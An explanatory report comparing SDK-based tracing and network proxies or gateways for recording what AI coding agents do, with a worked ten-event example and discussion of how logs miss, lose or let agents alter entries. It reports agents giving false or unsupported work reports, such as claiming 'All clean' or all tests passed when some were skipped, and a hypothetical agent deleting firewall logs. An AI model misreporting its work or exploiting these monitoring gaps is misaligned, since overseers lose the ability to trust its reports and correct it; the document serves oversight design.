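# Observing AI agents through an SDK or through the network: what each record shows and how far it can be trusted

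## What does an AI agent do, and where can its actions be observed?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can edit files, run commands and send requests to other services, sometimes for hours, and the person who set the task often sees only the final message. Anyone who must account for the agent's actions, such as a company's security team or a regulator investigating an accident, therefore depends on records of what it did. There are two common ways to get these records. The agent's own software can write them by calling a monitoring library, which usually comes as a software development kit (SDK). Alternatively, the agent's network traffic can pass through a proxy, a separate program that receives each request, forwards it and writes the record from outside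 the agent's software.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, explains why overseers want such records. An agent may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents that its operators never see, and its tools may work outside existing monitoring. In one of the agencies' scenarios, several agents together approve payments or update records, an error occurs, and the logs are too fragmented for anyone to determine which component caused it. The agencies advise operators to run several independent monitoring systems and to check the agents' reports against system logs. These checks are useful because the reports and logs sometimes differ.

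### The agent loop

The program around the model, called the harness, is ordinary software that sends the model prompts, executes the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model over the network. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or reading a file. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries out the action, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a final message, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

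"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model emits a tool's name and some arguments, and another program, often the harness, does the work. For a shell command, the harness starts a new process (a running program that the operating system tracks separately). That process may start others, and some of them send their own network traffic. The model's provider runs certain other tools. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches, page fetches and some code execution on its own servers, and one request from the harness can trigger several searches before any response comes back.

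A single agent can mix all of these. The Codex tool list that Bolin prints contains a local shell tool, a web search supplied by OpenAI's interface and a weather service configured by the user. Codex applies its sandbox, a set of limits on files and network access, only to its own shell tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Two tool calls that look similar in the conversation may therefore run on different machines under different restrictions.

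People say that SDK monitoring works only if "the agent cooperates", which could mean the harness or the model. Normally the harness calls the SDK, and the model has no part in it. AAIF's *Agent observability* gives the example of OpenHands, an open agent runtime with tracing built into its SDK. Developers wrote the tracing code, and the model does not have to choose to run it. A harness could log every tool call made by a model pursuing an aim its operators never intended, while a well-behaved model could run in a harness whose developers never added logging. Good behaviour by the model is therefore no evidence that the harness logs properly, or the reverse. The model can sometimes affect logging, however, because the harness executes its commands, and a command with wide enough permissions can reach the harness's settings or log files.

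### Two approaches to monitoring

Cooperative instrumentation is monitoring that depends on the observed software calling a logging library or a hook, a point where a program hands control to other code. Each step is usually recorded as a span, a timed entry in the trace of the whole run. The term "cooperative" comes from ARMO, a vendor that uses it because the data exist only if the agent's framework emits them. The description is fair, although ARMO sells operating-system-level monitoring and has a commercial reason to rank the alternatives lower.

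Network-level mediation means sending an agent's traffic through a separate component that can record, change or block it. The component may be a gateway for a whole company or a small proxy running beside one agent. It can act only on traffic that passes through it, so if the environment allows another route out, using the component is as voluntary as calling an SDK.

Origin, another vendor, compares the two approaches. A proxy between the model and the harness can observe the model's tool request and the result sent back. Anthropic, OpenAI and other harness makers have also begun to build in emitters for OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for such records. These logs carry much of the same information as the proxy's record, often with extra detail, but the two differ in who writes them.

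### Ground truth, and four questions to ask of a record

Ground truth is what the agent did and what effects followed, as distinct from any record of them. ARMO uses the term for its own operating-system evidence, which is a mistake because an operating-system log may be very good evidence but is still a log, with gaps. Wong and Chen (2026) are more careful in *ExecWeave*, a system for combining several kinds of evidence about one run. They separate what instrumentation reported from what a machine observed, and treat both as evidence. They point out that a log entry for a shell command does not prove that the corresponding process ran.

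Four questions help in judging any record: whether it is complete, accurate, attributable and safe from alteration.

Completeness depends on coverage, which is the share of the agent's actions of a given kind that the record contains. If an agent ran forty shell commands and the log holds thirty-eight, the log covers 95% of the shell commands. The same log may hold none of the file deletions those commands caused, so a coverage figure means little unless the kind of action is stated. The log alone doesn't show that there were forty commands, so measuring coverage takes a second source or an experiment with known actions. Records can also overcount, when software delivers the same event several times. Wong and Chen count occurrences separately from pieces of evidence, so that seventeen copies of one event are not counted as seventeen events.

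A log entry is accurate if it matches what happened, but that depends on how the reader interprets it. The same line might be read to mean that the model requested a command or that the command ran, and the first can be true when the second is false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with test results, in which an agent filtered a code checker's output down to its summary line and then reported "All clean". The line showed only that a check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

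Attributing a recorded action to the agent and run that caused it gets harder as the number of agents grows. A sub-agent may share a process with its parent, and two agents may issue commands through the same program. Matching entries by time alone is unreliable when several things happen at once. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted gap, since it can blame one agent for what another did. Even a correct attribution may not establish who is responsible. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker works through a trusted agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out the actions. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the problem to the record formats. Ordinary audit logs name the actor of each event but have no lasting identifier for the delegation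 behind it, meaning who gave which authority to whom. Tracing standards can carry such an identifier but do not define one.

The last question is whether anyone, including the agent, could have changed or deleted entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. Someone asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments without write access to logs, and requiring human approval before any request to delete logs is carried out. These measures protect existing entries, but the log may still be incomplete.

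### An example in ten events

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update one package in a project, run the project's tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes on the site that hosts the code. The harness runs on a machine that the developer's employer controls, and the model runs on its provider's servers.

| | Event | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness calls a hosted model | The harness |
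| 2 | The model's provider runs a web search on its own servers | The provider's servers |
| 3 | The harness reads a local file | The harness |
| 4 | A shell command installs a package | A package manager that the harness started through the shell |
| 5 | The package's install script contacts a second host | A script that the package manager started |
| 6 | That script deletes a local file | The same script |
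| 7 | A shell command runs local tests | A test program that the harness started through the shell |
| 8 | A shell command pushes a branch (a line of changes) to the code host | A version-control program that the harness started through the shell |
| 9 | The harness calls the code host's API to open the pull request | The harness |
| 10 | The agent tells the user that all tests passed, though two were skipped | The model, whose text the harness displays |

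Event 1 stands for many calls to the model, since every tool call the harness executes needs another round trip. In event 3, the harness opens the file itself, without starting a new process.

Neither the developer nor the model asked for events 5 and 6. The model requested an installation, and code inside the package did the rest. Until recently, *npm*, the standard package manager for JavaScript, let every package run scripts during installation, including packages that were installed only because another package needed them. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) recounts how an attacker compromised a release of axios, a JavaScript package, so that it pulled in a second package, which put a remote-access trojan on the machine during installation. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that version 12 of npm no longer runs dependencies' install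 scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. According to npm's documentation, the project's settings file lists the packages that may run scripts. In the example, the project has already approved this package. With an older version of npm, the same events would occur without any approval.

Event 10 differs from the other nine because it is itself an account of what happened. A record can reproduce the message exactly even when the message is false. The model need not be deceitful for this to happen, since it may just have summarized the test output carelessly. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. One of their cases, drawn from a separate set of reports that users had challenged, is similar to the example. An agent merged some changes, passed 225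 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the changes had not reached the pull request.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a milder result. It tested fourteen combinations of harness and model in small prepared repositories that offered a shortcut which would look finished. In twelve work runs each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. The two results are compatible because the assays counted one blatant failure in short tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, even a wrong number of files, in work of realistic length. The 37% is the better guide for the ordinary case, in which a developer reads a summary after a long session. Misreported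 checks like the one in event 10 are a small part of the problem, though. Of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 21 misreported the outcome of a check, while 110 overstated how complete the work was.

### Five observation points

An overseer could place an observer, or find an existing log, at five points around this run:

- The model API is the interface through which the harness sends prompts and receives responses. The provider can keep a log on its side.
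- The harness is where cooperative instrumentation normally sits, in the form of SDK calls or hooks.
- The operating system of the machine starts processes, opens files and makes network connections on behalf of every program there, and monitoring software can record these operations.
- The network, between the machine and everything outside it, is the place for a proxy or gateway.
- The receiving service is whatever stands at the far end of a connection. Here that means the package registry, the code host and the second host that the install script contacted, each of which may keep logs for its own purposes.

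In the example, the employer controls the harness, the machine and its network, and can set up recording on all three without asking anyone. Other organisations own the logs at the model API and the receiving services. The employer is a customer of the code host, which may well show it a history of pushes and pull requests. The employer has no such relationship with the owner of the second host, who may be the party under investigation.

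## How does monitoring through an SDK work, and what does it miss?

Of the five observation points in the example, the harness is closest to the model's requests. An SDK lets it record each tool call before the call runs and each result on its way back to the model. Many agent SDKs follow OpenTelemetry, which supplies logging libraries and a shared vocabulary for log entries. Engineers built the libraries to find slow or failing requests in ordinary software services, and several design choices that suit that purpose cause problems when someone uses a trace as evidence.

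### One tool call, from start to storage

In event 4 of the example, the agent installs a package through the shell. The model's response contains a tool call, which the harness passes to the part of its code that runs shell commands. If a developer has instrumented that code, it requests a new span from the SDK before starting the command. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for these libraries, defines the next steps. If another span is already open, the new one takes its trace ID, a number shared by every step of the run. Otherwise the SDK generates a new trace ID. A component called the sampler then determines whether to keep the span, and the SDK gives the span its own ID either way. The program can still write to a span that the sampler has rejected, but the SDK discards the data. The default sampler keeps every top-level span and applies the same decision to the spans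 beneath it.

The harness then sets the span's attributes, which are named fields such as the tool's name, and the SDK stores the ID of the parent span, which here covers the agent's whole turn. The harness runs the command and closes the span when the command returns. Only closed spans enter the export queue, which is in the harness's memory, so the process being observed holds the only copy of each span until export. For Go programs, OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go* sets a default queue size of 2,048 spans and a default delay of five seconds before export. An exporter then sends the spans in batches over the network, either directly to a database or to a collector, a separate program that filters and forwards records.

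With made-up values, and with field names from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the stored span for event 4 might look like this:

```
name            execute_tool shell
kind            INTERNAL
trace_id        7c1e0b52d94f4a6e8b3d2f60a19c5e47
span_id         5ad31f08c2b7e946
parent_span_id  e20c97b4416fd83a
start           2026-10-05T09:14:02.118Z
end             2026-10-05T09:14:10.460Z
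status          UNSET

gen_ai.operation.name       execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name            shell
gen_ai.tool.type            function
gen_ai.tool.call.id         call_k3Vd81

gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  {"command": "npm install example-lib@2.4.1"}
gen_ai.tool.call.result     "changed 1 package in 8s"
```

The status UNSET means only that no code marked the span as failed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, always ends the main span for a tool call as UNSET and marks errors on a child span that covers the execution, according to Anthropic's documentation. A search for errors in the main tool spans will therefore find none, even if commands failed.

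### The vocabulary and its defaults

The point of a shared vocabulary is that a search written for one agent also works on another. These are the main fields:

| Field | What it holds | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of step, such as `chat` for a model call or `execute_tool` | Yes |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The service that supplies the model | Yes, on model calls |
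| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model requested and the model that answered | If available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session | If available |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | The length of the prompt and of the response, in tokens (fragments of text) | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The tool, and an identifier for this one call | Recommended |
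| `error.type` | The kind of error, if the step failed | Yes, on failure |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the model asked the tool to do, and what came back | No |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The standing instructions, the conversation sent to the model, and its reply | No |

Every field that begins with `gen_ai` has the status Development, so its name or meaning may still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of five successive releases. One of them replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a saved search for the old name would miss every entry written with the new one. OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the vendor TrueFoundry, that the repository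 still had no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry also tells libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep writing the old names until someone opts in to the new ones. Two agents in one company may therefore record the same action under different field names.

The provider's name is a required field, but it can be wrong. Many services accept requests in the format of OpenAI's interface, and a library that identifies the provider only by this format may record `openai` when another company runs the model. OpenTelemetry warns of this and suggests checking the model names and the server's address.

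The two bottom rows of the table matter most to an overseer because they hold the content of the agent's work. OpenTelemetry tells libraries not to capture this content by default, and coding agents generally leave it out too. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that Microsoft's VS Code Copilot exports only metadata by default, such as model names, token counts and durations. Niemi, writing for the monitoring company Elastic, notes that Claude Code redacts prompts and tool arguments by default. Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, includes full detail. Under the usual defaults, the sample span loses its last two lines. Events 4, 7 and 8, in which the agent installs a package, runs the tests and pushes a branch, then leave three shell spans that differ only in their identifiers and times, so an overseer can't tell from them which was the installation and which was the push.

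### Four ways to add the logging calls

A developer can write the calls by hand. Elastic's *AI agent observability for Microsoft Foundry* gives sample code for a custom agent, in which one function opens a span around the whole run and another opens a span around each model call. Hand-written calls can record anything the developer thinks of, but they are easy to get slightly wrong. In Elastic's sample, the only line that closes the model-call span runs after the model replies. Only closed spans are sent, so a failed model call would leave no span of its own. The error could still appear on the span for the whole run, because the sample handles failures there.

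With automatic patching, developers don't have to edit the code by hand. When the program starts, the instrumentation replaces some of a library's functions with versions that open a span, call the original function and close the span. On Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, a single line of configuration can inject the SDK into a Python agent. Coverage depends on which library the agent uses. The Microsoft patch that Elastic describes covers model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents, provided they go through Microsoft's own interface. It is off by default and produces no spans unless someone sets an environment variable and activates the patch before the first agent runs. Automatic patches in general can also miss tool calls, because application code often runs tools directly. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, developers should instrument by hand whatever the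 patches do not cover.

Framework adapters work one level up, in agent frameworks, which are ready-made libraries for building harnesses. These frameworks have defined points at which a step begins or ends, and an adapter turns these into spans. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents A2E, a system that does this for nine frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Its monitor has three layers. An SDK layer detects an activity in a particular framework, a semantic layer classifies it, for example as a model call or a tool call, and a span layer records when it ran and which operation it belonged to. Supporting a new framework requires only a new adapter in the SDK layer.

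A2E runs agents on standard tests and uses the traces to compare how well different harnesses perform, so its makers prefer adapters to proxies. They argue that sending model calls through a proxy may change the model's settings or the path of a call, so that the trace no longer describes the agent's normal behaviour. This is a fair argument for instrumentation, but the experiments measure how well agents plan, use tools and finish tasks, not what share of their actions the monitor caught. Wang and colleagues also caution that a framework's presence in A2E's registry does not mean that every pairing of framework and test has passed end-to-end validation. Their description of the finished trace as "a causal account of agent behavior" is too strong, because a parent-child link records that one operation started inside another, but not why the model chose it.

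Coding agents increasingly come with built-in telemetry. Copilot emits traces, metrics and events, Codex exports structured log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports metrics and log events, with traces still in beta. Anthropic's Agent SDK, for developers who build their own agents, runs the same program as Claude Code and emits the same data. Built-in telemetry is the easiest kind to switch on, and probably reflects the best knowledge of the harness, since the people who wrote the harness also chose what to log. But the customer has to accept their choice. With tracing and content capture both on, Claude Code stores the output of file reads, shell commands and several other tools, but nothing for calls that raise an error, which are the ones an investigator is likely to want.

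### What the harness can record best

When the content fields are switched on, the harness record contains information that would be hard to reconstruct from elsewhere. It includes the action as the model requested it, with its arguments, before a shell or package manager turns it into dozens of smaller operations. It also includes local steps that send nothing over the network, such as event 3, where the harness reads a file.

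It also shows where each step belongs in the run. In Claude Code's traces, every user prompt opens a top-level span, with model calls and tool calls nested beneath it. A sub-agent's calls appear under the tool call that created it. This largely solves the attribution problem from the example of several agents sharing one process. The log events that Niemi lists include the user's email address, a session ID, a prompt ID and a sequence number. If the harness numbers every event before sending it, a gap in the sequence indicates a lost entry.

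Monitoring through an SDK can also record approvals. Claude Code records whether a tool call went ahead automatically or after the user approved it, and a separate span measures the wait for permission. After an accident, whether a person approved a command may matter as much as what it did. The approval does not pass through a gateway that handles only model traffic. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway and also offers a harness, writes that the gateway's record is "not, by itself, a complete agent trace", because planning, retrieval and local tool work never pass through it.

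### Why entries go missing

The simplest cause of a missing entry is code that nobody instrumented. The code runs as usual but the SDK records nothing, so the record looks the same as if the action had never happened. An adapter can also miss a single run. In Elastic's guide, the developer passes the LangGraph tracer as an argument each time the program invokes the agent, and an invocation without it leaves no LangGraph spans.

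Child processes are the largest gap for coding agents. The SDK runs inside the harness's process, so it can record that the harness started a shell. It cannot follow the package manager that the shell starts, or the install script after that, because they are separate programs. OpenTelemetry has a partial remedy in which the parent passes its trace ID to the child, and the child labels its own spans with it. Anthropic has built this into Claude Code. When tracing is active, shell commands inherit the trace ID but not the address or credentials for exporting records, so a test program with its own tracing needs separate settings before it can send anything. Withholding the credentials also keeps them away from whatever the agent runs. The remedy works only for programs written to use the trace ID, and the install script in events 5 and 6 is unlikely to be one of them. Tracing in the operating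 system's kernel can follow child processes whether or not they use the ID.

Sometimes the spans exist but nothing connects them. The SDK passes the trace ID along automatically when one agent hands work to another over ordinary web requests, but if the handoff goes through a message queue, Elastic explains, the developer has to copy the ID into the message and read it out at the other end. Otherwise, one job shows up as several unrelated traces. A proxy can cause a similar break. If Claude Code's model traffic goes through a custom proxy address, the program by default stops attaching the trace ID to its requests, because some proxies reject headers they do not recognise. An administrator has to turn the header back on to keep the two records connected.

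Sampling discards entries to save money. A sampler that keeps a fixed share of traces usually decides by trace ID, so it keeps or discards whole runs. For a collector, Elastic suggests keeping every trace with an error, every trace that took longer than five seconds, and 10% of the rest. A long coding session would be kept, but a short run that deleted the wrong file in under a second and returned no error would have only a 10% chance of being kept. Elastic also notes in the same guide that an agent can finish without any technical error and still be wrong, so a quick run that reports success may still be worth keeping. For agents that send their spans directly, without a collector, Elastic recommends keeping 100% of traces at first.

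Full queues and broken connections cause unintended losses. When its queue fills up, the Go library drops spans unless the developer has set it to make the program wait. A single coding agent will rarely produce 2,048 spans in five seconds, but a server that runs many agents in one process might. Any agent's queue could also fill up if its collector stops responding. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* recommends queues of 4,096 to 8,192 spans in production and advises operators to watch the collector's count of dropped spans. The connection can also fail at login. If a company uses a script to supply Claude Code's export credentials and the script breaks, the company receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud export through their own network, so a list of permitted addresses that omits the collector also blocks the log.

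A crash destroys any spans that have not yet been exported. With the Go SDK's default settings, that includes spans that finished in roughly the last five seconds and every span still open. The open spans include the span for the command that was running at the time and the span for the whole run, which closes last. OpenTelemetry specifies a shutdown procedure and a way to export everything immediately, but a process cannot use either if the operating system kills it outright.

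Some of these losses are easier to notice afterwards than others. The sampling rate is known, a collector can count the spans it drops, and a crash leaves child spans whose parent never arrived. Uninstrumented code and child processes leave no similar sign that anything is missing.

Finally, the observed process can alter the record, at least until export. OpenTelemetry's conventions provide for hooks inside the process that can change messages before the SDK records them, for example to remove a password, so the process controls what text is stored. Settings can also affect the record. A project's settings file can switch off one type of Claude Code's export unless an administrator has fixed that setting centrally. Before version 2.1.217, a developer's settings could also send part of the telemetry somewhere other than the company's collector, but managed settings now lock the destination.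 After export, the process has less control over the record. The key that Elastic's guide asks for needs only permission to write events, so a process with such a key can add false entries but cannot delete those that have already arrived.

### The ten events as the harness records them

The table applies when the harness records a span for every model call and every tool call that it executes, and every span reaches storage.

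| | Event | SDK record with default settings | With content switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call to the hosted model | Yes: model, duration, token counts | Also the prompt and the response |
| 2 | Web search on the provider's servers | No entry of its own | Only what the provider's response includes |
| 3 | Harness reads a file | Yes: tool name and time | Also the path and the text |
| 4 | Shell command installs a package | Yes, as an unspecified shell call | Also the command and its printed output |
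| 5 | Install script contacts a second host | No | No, unless the script prints it |
| 6 | Install script deletes a file | No | No, unless the script prints it |
| 7 | Shell command runs the tests | Yes, as an unspecified shell call | Also the output, with the two skipped tests if the program lists them |
| 8 | Shell command pushes a branch | Yes, as an unspecified shell call | Also the command and the code host's reply, as printed |
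| 9 | Harness opens the pull request | Yes: tool name and time | Also the request and the reply |
| 10 | Agent reports that all tests passed | Only that a last model call took place | The exact message |

The default settings record enough for a bill or a performance chart, but not enough for much of an investigation. With content recording switched on, the harness log has a nearly complete record of the model's requests and the results returned to it, but still omits events 5 and 6. Its entry for event 4 would be accurate but incomplete, showing an ordinary installation that finished without error.

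A reader can also use the content column to check event 10. The trace contains both the output of event 7 and the agent's final message, and comparing them shows that two tests did not run.

### Three kinds of testimony

An overseer may have three accounts of the run: the model's own report, the harness log, and a log stored where the agent cannot reach it. Each is stronger evidence than the one before it.

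The model's report is the least reliable record because nothing forces it to match events, and Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in many real reports. Some agents in their study admitted errors after a user challenged them, and those errors give a rough idea of how much a harness log would help. In about 6% of those cases, the agent had misreported the result of a check, and a log with tool results would probably have shown the error in seconds. In about a third, it had overstated how much of the work was complete. A log helps there too, since it lists the agent's steps, but someone still has to compare them with the task. These proportions come from claims that a user already doubted, so they may not hold for errors nobody noticed.

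An agent's report can also leave out important information. Wang and colleagues examined two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the same task: making an older scientific package work with a newer version of a library it depends on. In the Google ADK harness, the agent made six shell calls to inspect the code, then ran out of time without changing anything. In the LangGraph harness, it took 22 tool steps. It patched and built the package and got the example in the package's documentation to work, but ran out of time before the tests. The agent didn't tell the user how far it had got in either run, and A2E scored both at zero for "failure transparency". The score does not indicate deceit, since both runs hit the time limit, and two runs are too few to show how common such omissions are. But the traces show that one run barely began and the other nearly finished, a difference missing from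 the agent's reports.

The harness log ranks higher because it is written by ordinary code, which does not summarise and is not biased towards reporting the task as finished. The log's errors come from the causes above and are mostly gaps. But the log describes only what the harness did, and readers can easily infer more from it. "Tool call succeeded" means only that the tool returned without an error, and Wong and Chen's warning about logged shell commands applies to every tool span.

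Storing the log outside the agent's reach makes it safer from later changes but doesn't add any missing events. A digital signature would only show that the incomplete log hasn't been altered. The best record outside the agent's reach is one that another observer wrote independently, such as the code host's own list of pushes for event 8.

The ranking applies to evidence of what happened. The model's messages are often the only evidence of why the agent acted as it did, and the harness log is useful for this purpose mainly because it preserves them.

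### The case for trusting the harness

Defenders of SDKs can reply that most of these failures come from poor setup rather than the method itself. Apart from tools that the provider runs, the model can act only through the harness. If all its tool calls there go through one function, a few lines of logging in that function will record them all, including calls to tools that developers add later, a guarantee that few other monitoring points offer.

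The guarantee holds only if the harness runs outside the sandbox. The harness would run on its own machine, or at least under its own account, and send commands into an isolated environment where the agent's shell can't access the harness's code, settings or credentials. Nothing the model can request would then reach the log, although the harness still writes it. A coding agent on a developer's laptop often has weaker protection, because the harness and its commands run on the same machine and only the sandbox's rules separate them.

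The export settings would also need to change. OpenTelemetry's usual queue is designed so that a logging problem never holds up the application. A harness meant to produce evidence could instead write each entry before running the command, wait for confirmation that the collector has stored it, and refuse to continue without one. The Go library has an option to wait when its queue is full, and Elastic's sample collector has a similar setting. Neither goes that far, but both show that engineers already accept some delay to avoid losing records. A few milliseconds per tool call would add little to the running time of an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

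This defence succeeds for tool calls but is much weaker for their effects. A shell command can do anything its permissions allow, and the harness receives only the output, so it may log every request perfectly and still miss most of the consequences. This limit is serious for coding agents, which depend heavily on the shell. The log shows more of what the agent did when the harness relies more on narrow tools, such as one that reads a named file or opens a pull request.

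### The price of keeping the content

OpenTelemetry cites good reasons for leaving out prompts and tool arguments by default: storage costs, legal requirements and the need to keep user data away from staff who only maintain the systems. In the example, the file that the harness reads in event 3 might contain a database password, and the test output in event 7 might include real customer records. Recording content would copy both into a monitoring system that may be open to far more people than the project itself.

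The recorded data can be much larger than the conversation itself, because the harness resends the conversation with every model call. If a span for each call stores the full input, and each of *n* steps adds *s* kilobytes, the total is about *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. An agent that makes 200 calls and adds 2 kilobytes each time ends with a conversation of 400 kilobytes, but its spans hold about 40 megabytes, a hundred times as much. Libraries may shorten the text to limit this. Claude Code cuts content fields at 60 kilobytes by default, and for tool output it records the original length, so a reader can see that text is missing.

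OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems keep the content in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the span. The separate store can have stricter access rules, and a company can delete personal data from it on schedule without losing the rest of the trace. After the deletion, an investigator could still see, for example, that a shell call took place at 09:14 and lasted eight seconds, but the span's reference would point to a command that had been deleted.

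A filter can remove secrets such as passwords before storage, either inside the agent's process or in the collector. Filtering inside the process keeps secrets from leaving the machine, but it lets the observed software influence what the record contains. The agent can't control a filter in the collector, but secrets must cross the network to reach it. Companies that handle sensitive data will usually prefer to filter inside the process, and they should then keep the filter's code and settings where the agent cannot change them.

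## How does routing an agent's traffic through a proxy or sidecar work?

Event 5 of the example, the install script's connection to a second host, leaves no entry in the harness log. But a proxy on the route to that host can record the connection no matter which program opened it. How much the proxy can record depends on how the traffic reaches it and whether it can decrypt that traffic. Most of an agent's traffic is HTTPS, which is ordinary web requests (HTTP) sent over a connection encrypted with the TLS protocol.

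### An explicit forward proxy

In the simplest arrangement, an administrator gives each program the proxy's address, usually in an environment variable, a named setting that a program inherits from whatever started it. For an unencrypted request, the program connects to the proxy and states the full web address it wants, and the proxy forwards the request. For HTTPS, the program first sends a short request called CONNECT. According to MDN's *CONNECT request method*, its target consists only of a host and a port:

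```
CONNECT api.codehost.example:443 HTTP/1.1
```

The proxy connects to that host, reports success and copies data in both directions until the tunnel closes. Encryption starts inside the tunnel, so the proxy can't read what passes through. A tunnel can also carry non-web traffic, such as SSH, which many developers use to push code. MDN therefore advises proxy operators to limit tunnels to known ports or a list of safe destinations.

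An explicit proxy receives traffic from the programs that follow the proxy setting. In the example, these might be the harness, the package manager, the install script and the version-control program, but each has to support proxies. *Proxy Modes*, part of the manual for the open-source interception proxy mitmproxy, warns that some applications ignore the operating system's proxy setting. The setting may also fail to reach a program that would have followed it. Claude Code runs its background agents under one supervisor process, which inherits its environment from whichever shell (command window) started it. A proxy address set in one shell may silently fail to reach those agents, so Anthropic advises putting the address in a settings file.

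### Redirection to a sidecar

Transparent redirection needs no proxy setting. The kernel, the core of the operating system, changes the destination of outgoing connections so they arrive at a local proxy. The proxy is often a sidecar, which runs beside one workload and usually shares its network address.

Istio, a system that manages traffic between services on Kubernetes, sets this up with a small container that installs the kernel rules before the application starts. iximiuz Labs traces what happens when the application opens a connection. The rules change the destination port to 15001, where Istio's proxy, Envoy, is listening. Envoy identifies the original destination and opens a new connection to it. The rules exempt connections from Envoy, so this one isn't redirected back to the proxy.

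The rules apply to the workload's network rather than to a particular program, so they also cover child processes. In event 5, the install script's connection would reach the sidecar even if the script wasn't written to use a proxy. A sidecar that serves a single agent also makes attribution easier, because every connection it receives comes from that agent's environment. However, the connection alone doesn't show whether the harness, a sub-agent or a test program opened it.

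### A gateway for model calls

A model gateway is a proxy that an organisation runs between the harness and the model's provider. In the Claude Code instructions for agentgateway, an open gateway, the administrator puts the provider's key in the gateway's configuration, starts the gateway and sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to its address. Claude Code then sends its model requests there instead of to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway*, the developer signs in to the gateway with a credential that the organisation issues. Anthropic also says that a managed setting can make the gateway the only model destination Claude Code may use.

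Because the harness connects to the gateway as its destination, the gateway can decrypt the requests with its own ordinary certificate. It receives event 1 in full. Each model request contains the conversation so far, so the gateway can also record the tool calls the model made and the results the harness sent back. It receives nothing directly from the shell commands or the install script. A few of Claude Code's own requests also bypass the gateway. For example, its check that a web address is safe to fetch goes straight to Anthropic.

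Some of the gateway's information about tools comes from the harness. Claude Code can add a header to its requests that lists how long recent tool calls took, although this is off by default when the requests go to a custom address. The harness measures those times, includes at most 32 of them and omits the header from some requests. A gateway that stores the header therefore has an independent record of what the harness reported, but no measurement of its own. The gateway also relies on Claude Code for each sub-agent's ID, which is useful for attribution only if the harness assigns it correctly.

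### A gateway for tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a harness use tools supplied by other programs, called MCP servers. For example, a code host might run a server with tools for opening pull requests and commenting on them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ways to send messages between the harness and a server, stdio and Streamable HTTP. With stdio, the harness starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges lines of text with it. With Streamable HTTP, the harness sends each message as a separate POST, a web request that submits data.

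An MCP gateway can proxy traffic to servers that use HTTP, but it receives nothing from those that use stdio. AuthZed, a vendor, gives the example of an agent that queries a production database through a local server without the gateway recording anything. If the database is on another machine, a sidecar could record the local server's connection to it, but not which tool caused the connection.

Until this year, a gateway had to parse the body of each message to find out which tool the harness was calling, as Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* points out. The revision of July 2026 requires the harness to copy the method and the tool's name into headers:

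```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_pull_request
```

Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends these headers to gateway operators, who can now route and authorise calls without reading the body. Servers still act on the body, and Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires them to reject a request whose headers don't match the body. A gateway that logs only a request's headers should also log the server's reply, because otherwise a rejected request would look like a tool call that ran. The revision also removed the protocol's session ID, so gateways can no longer use it to group the calls from one run. Requests carry the client program's name and version instead, but these would be the same for two agents in the same harness.

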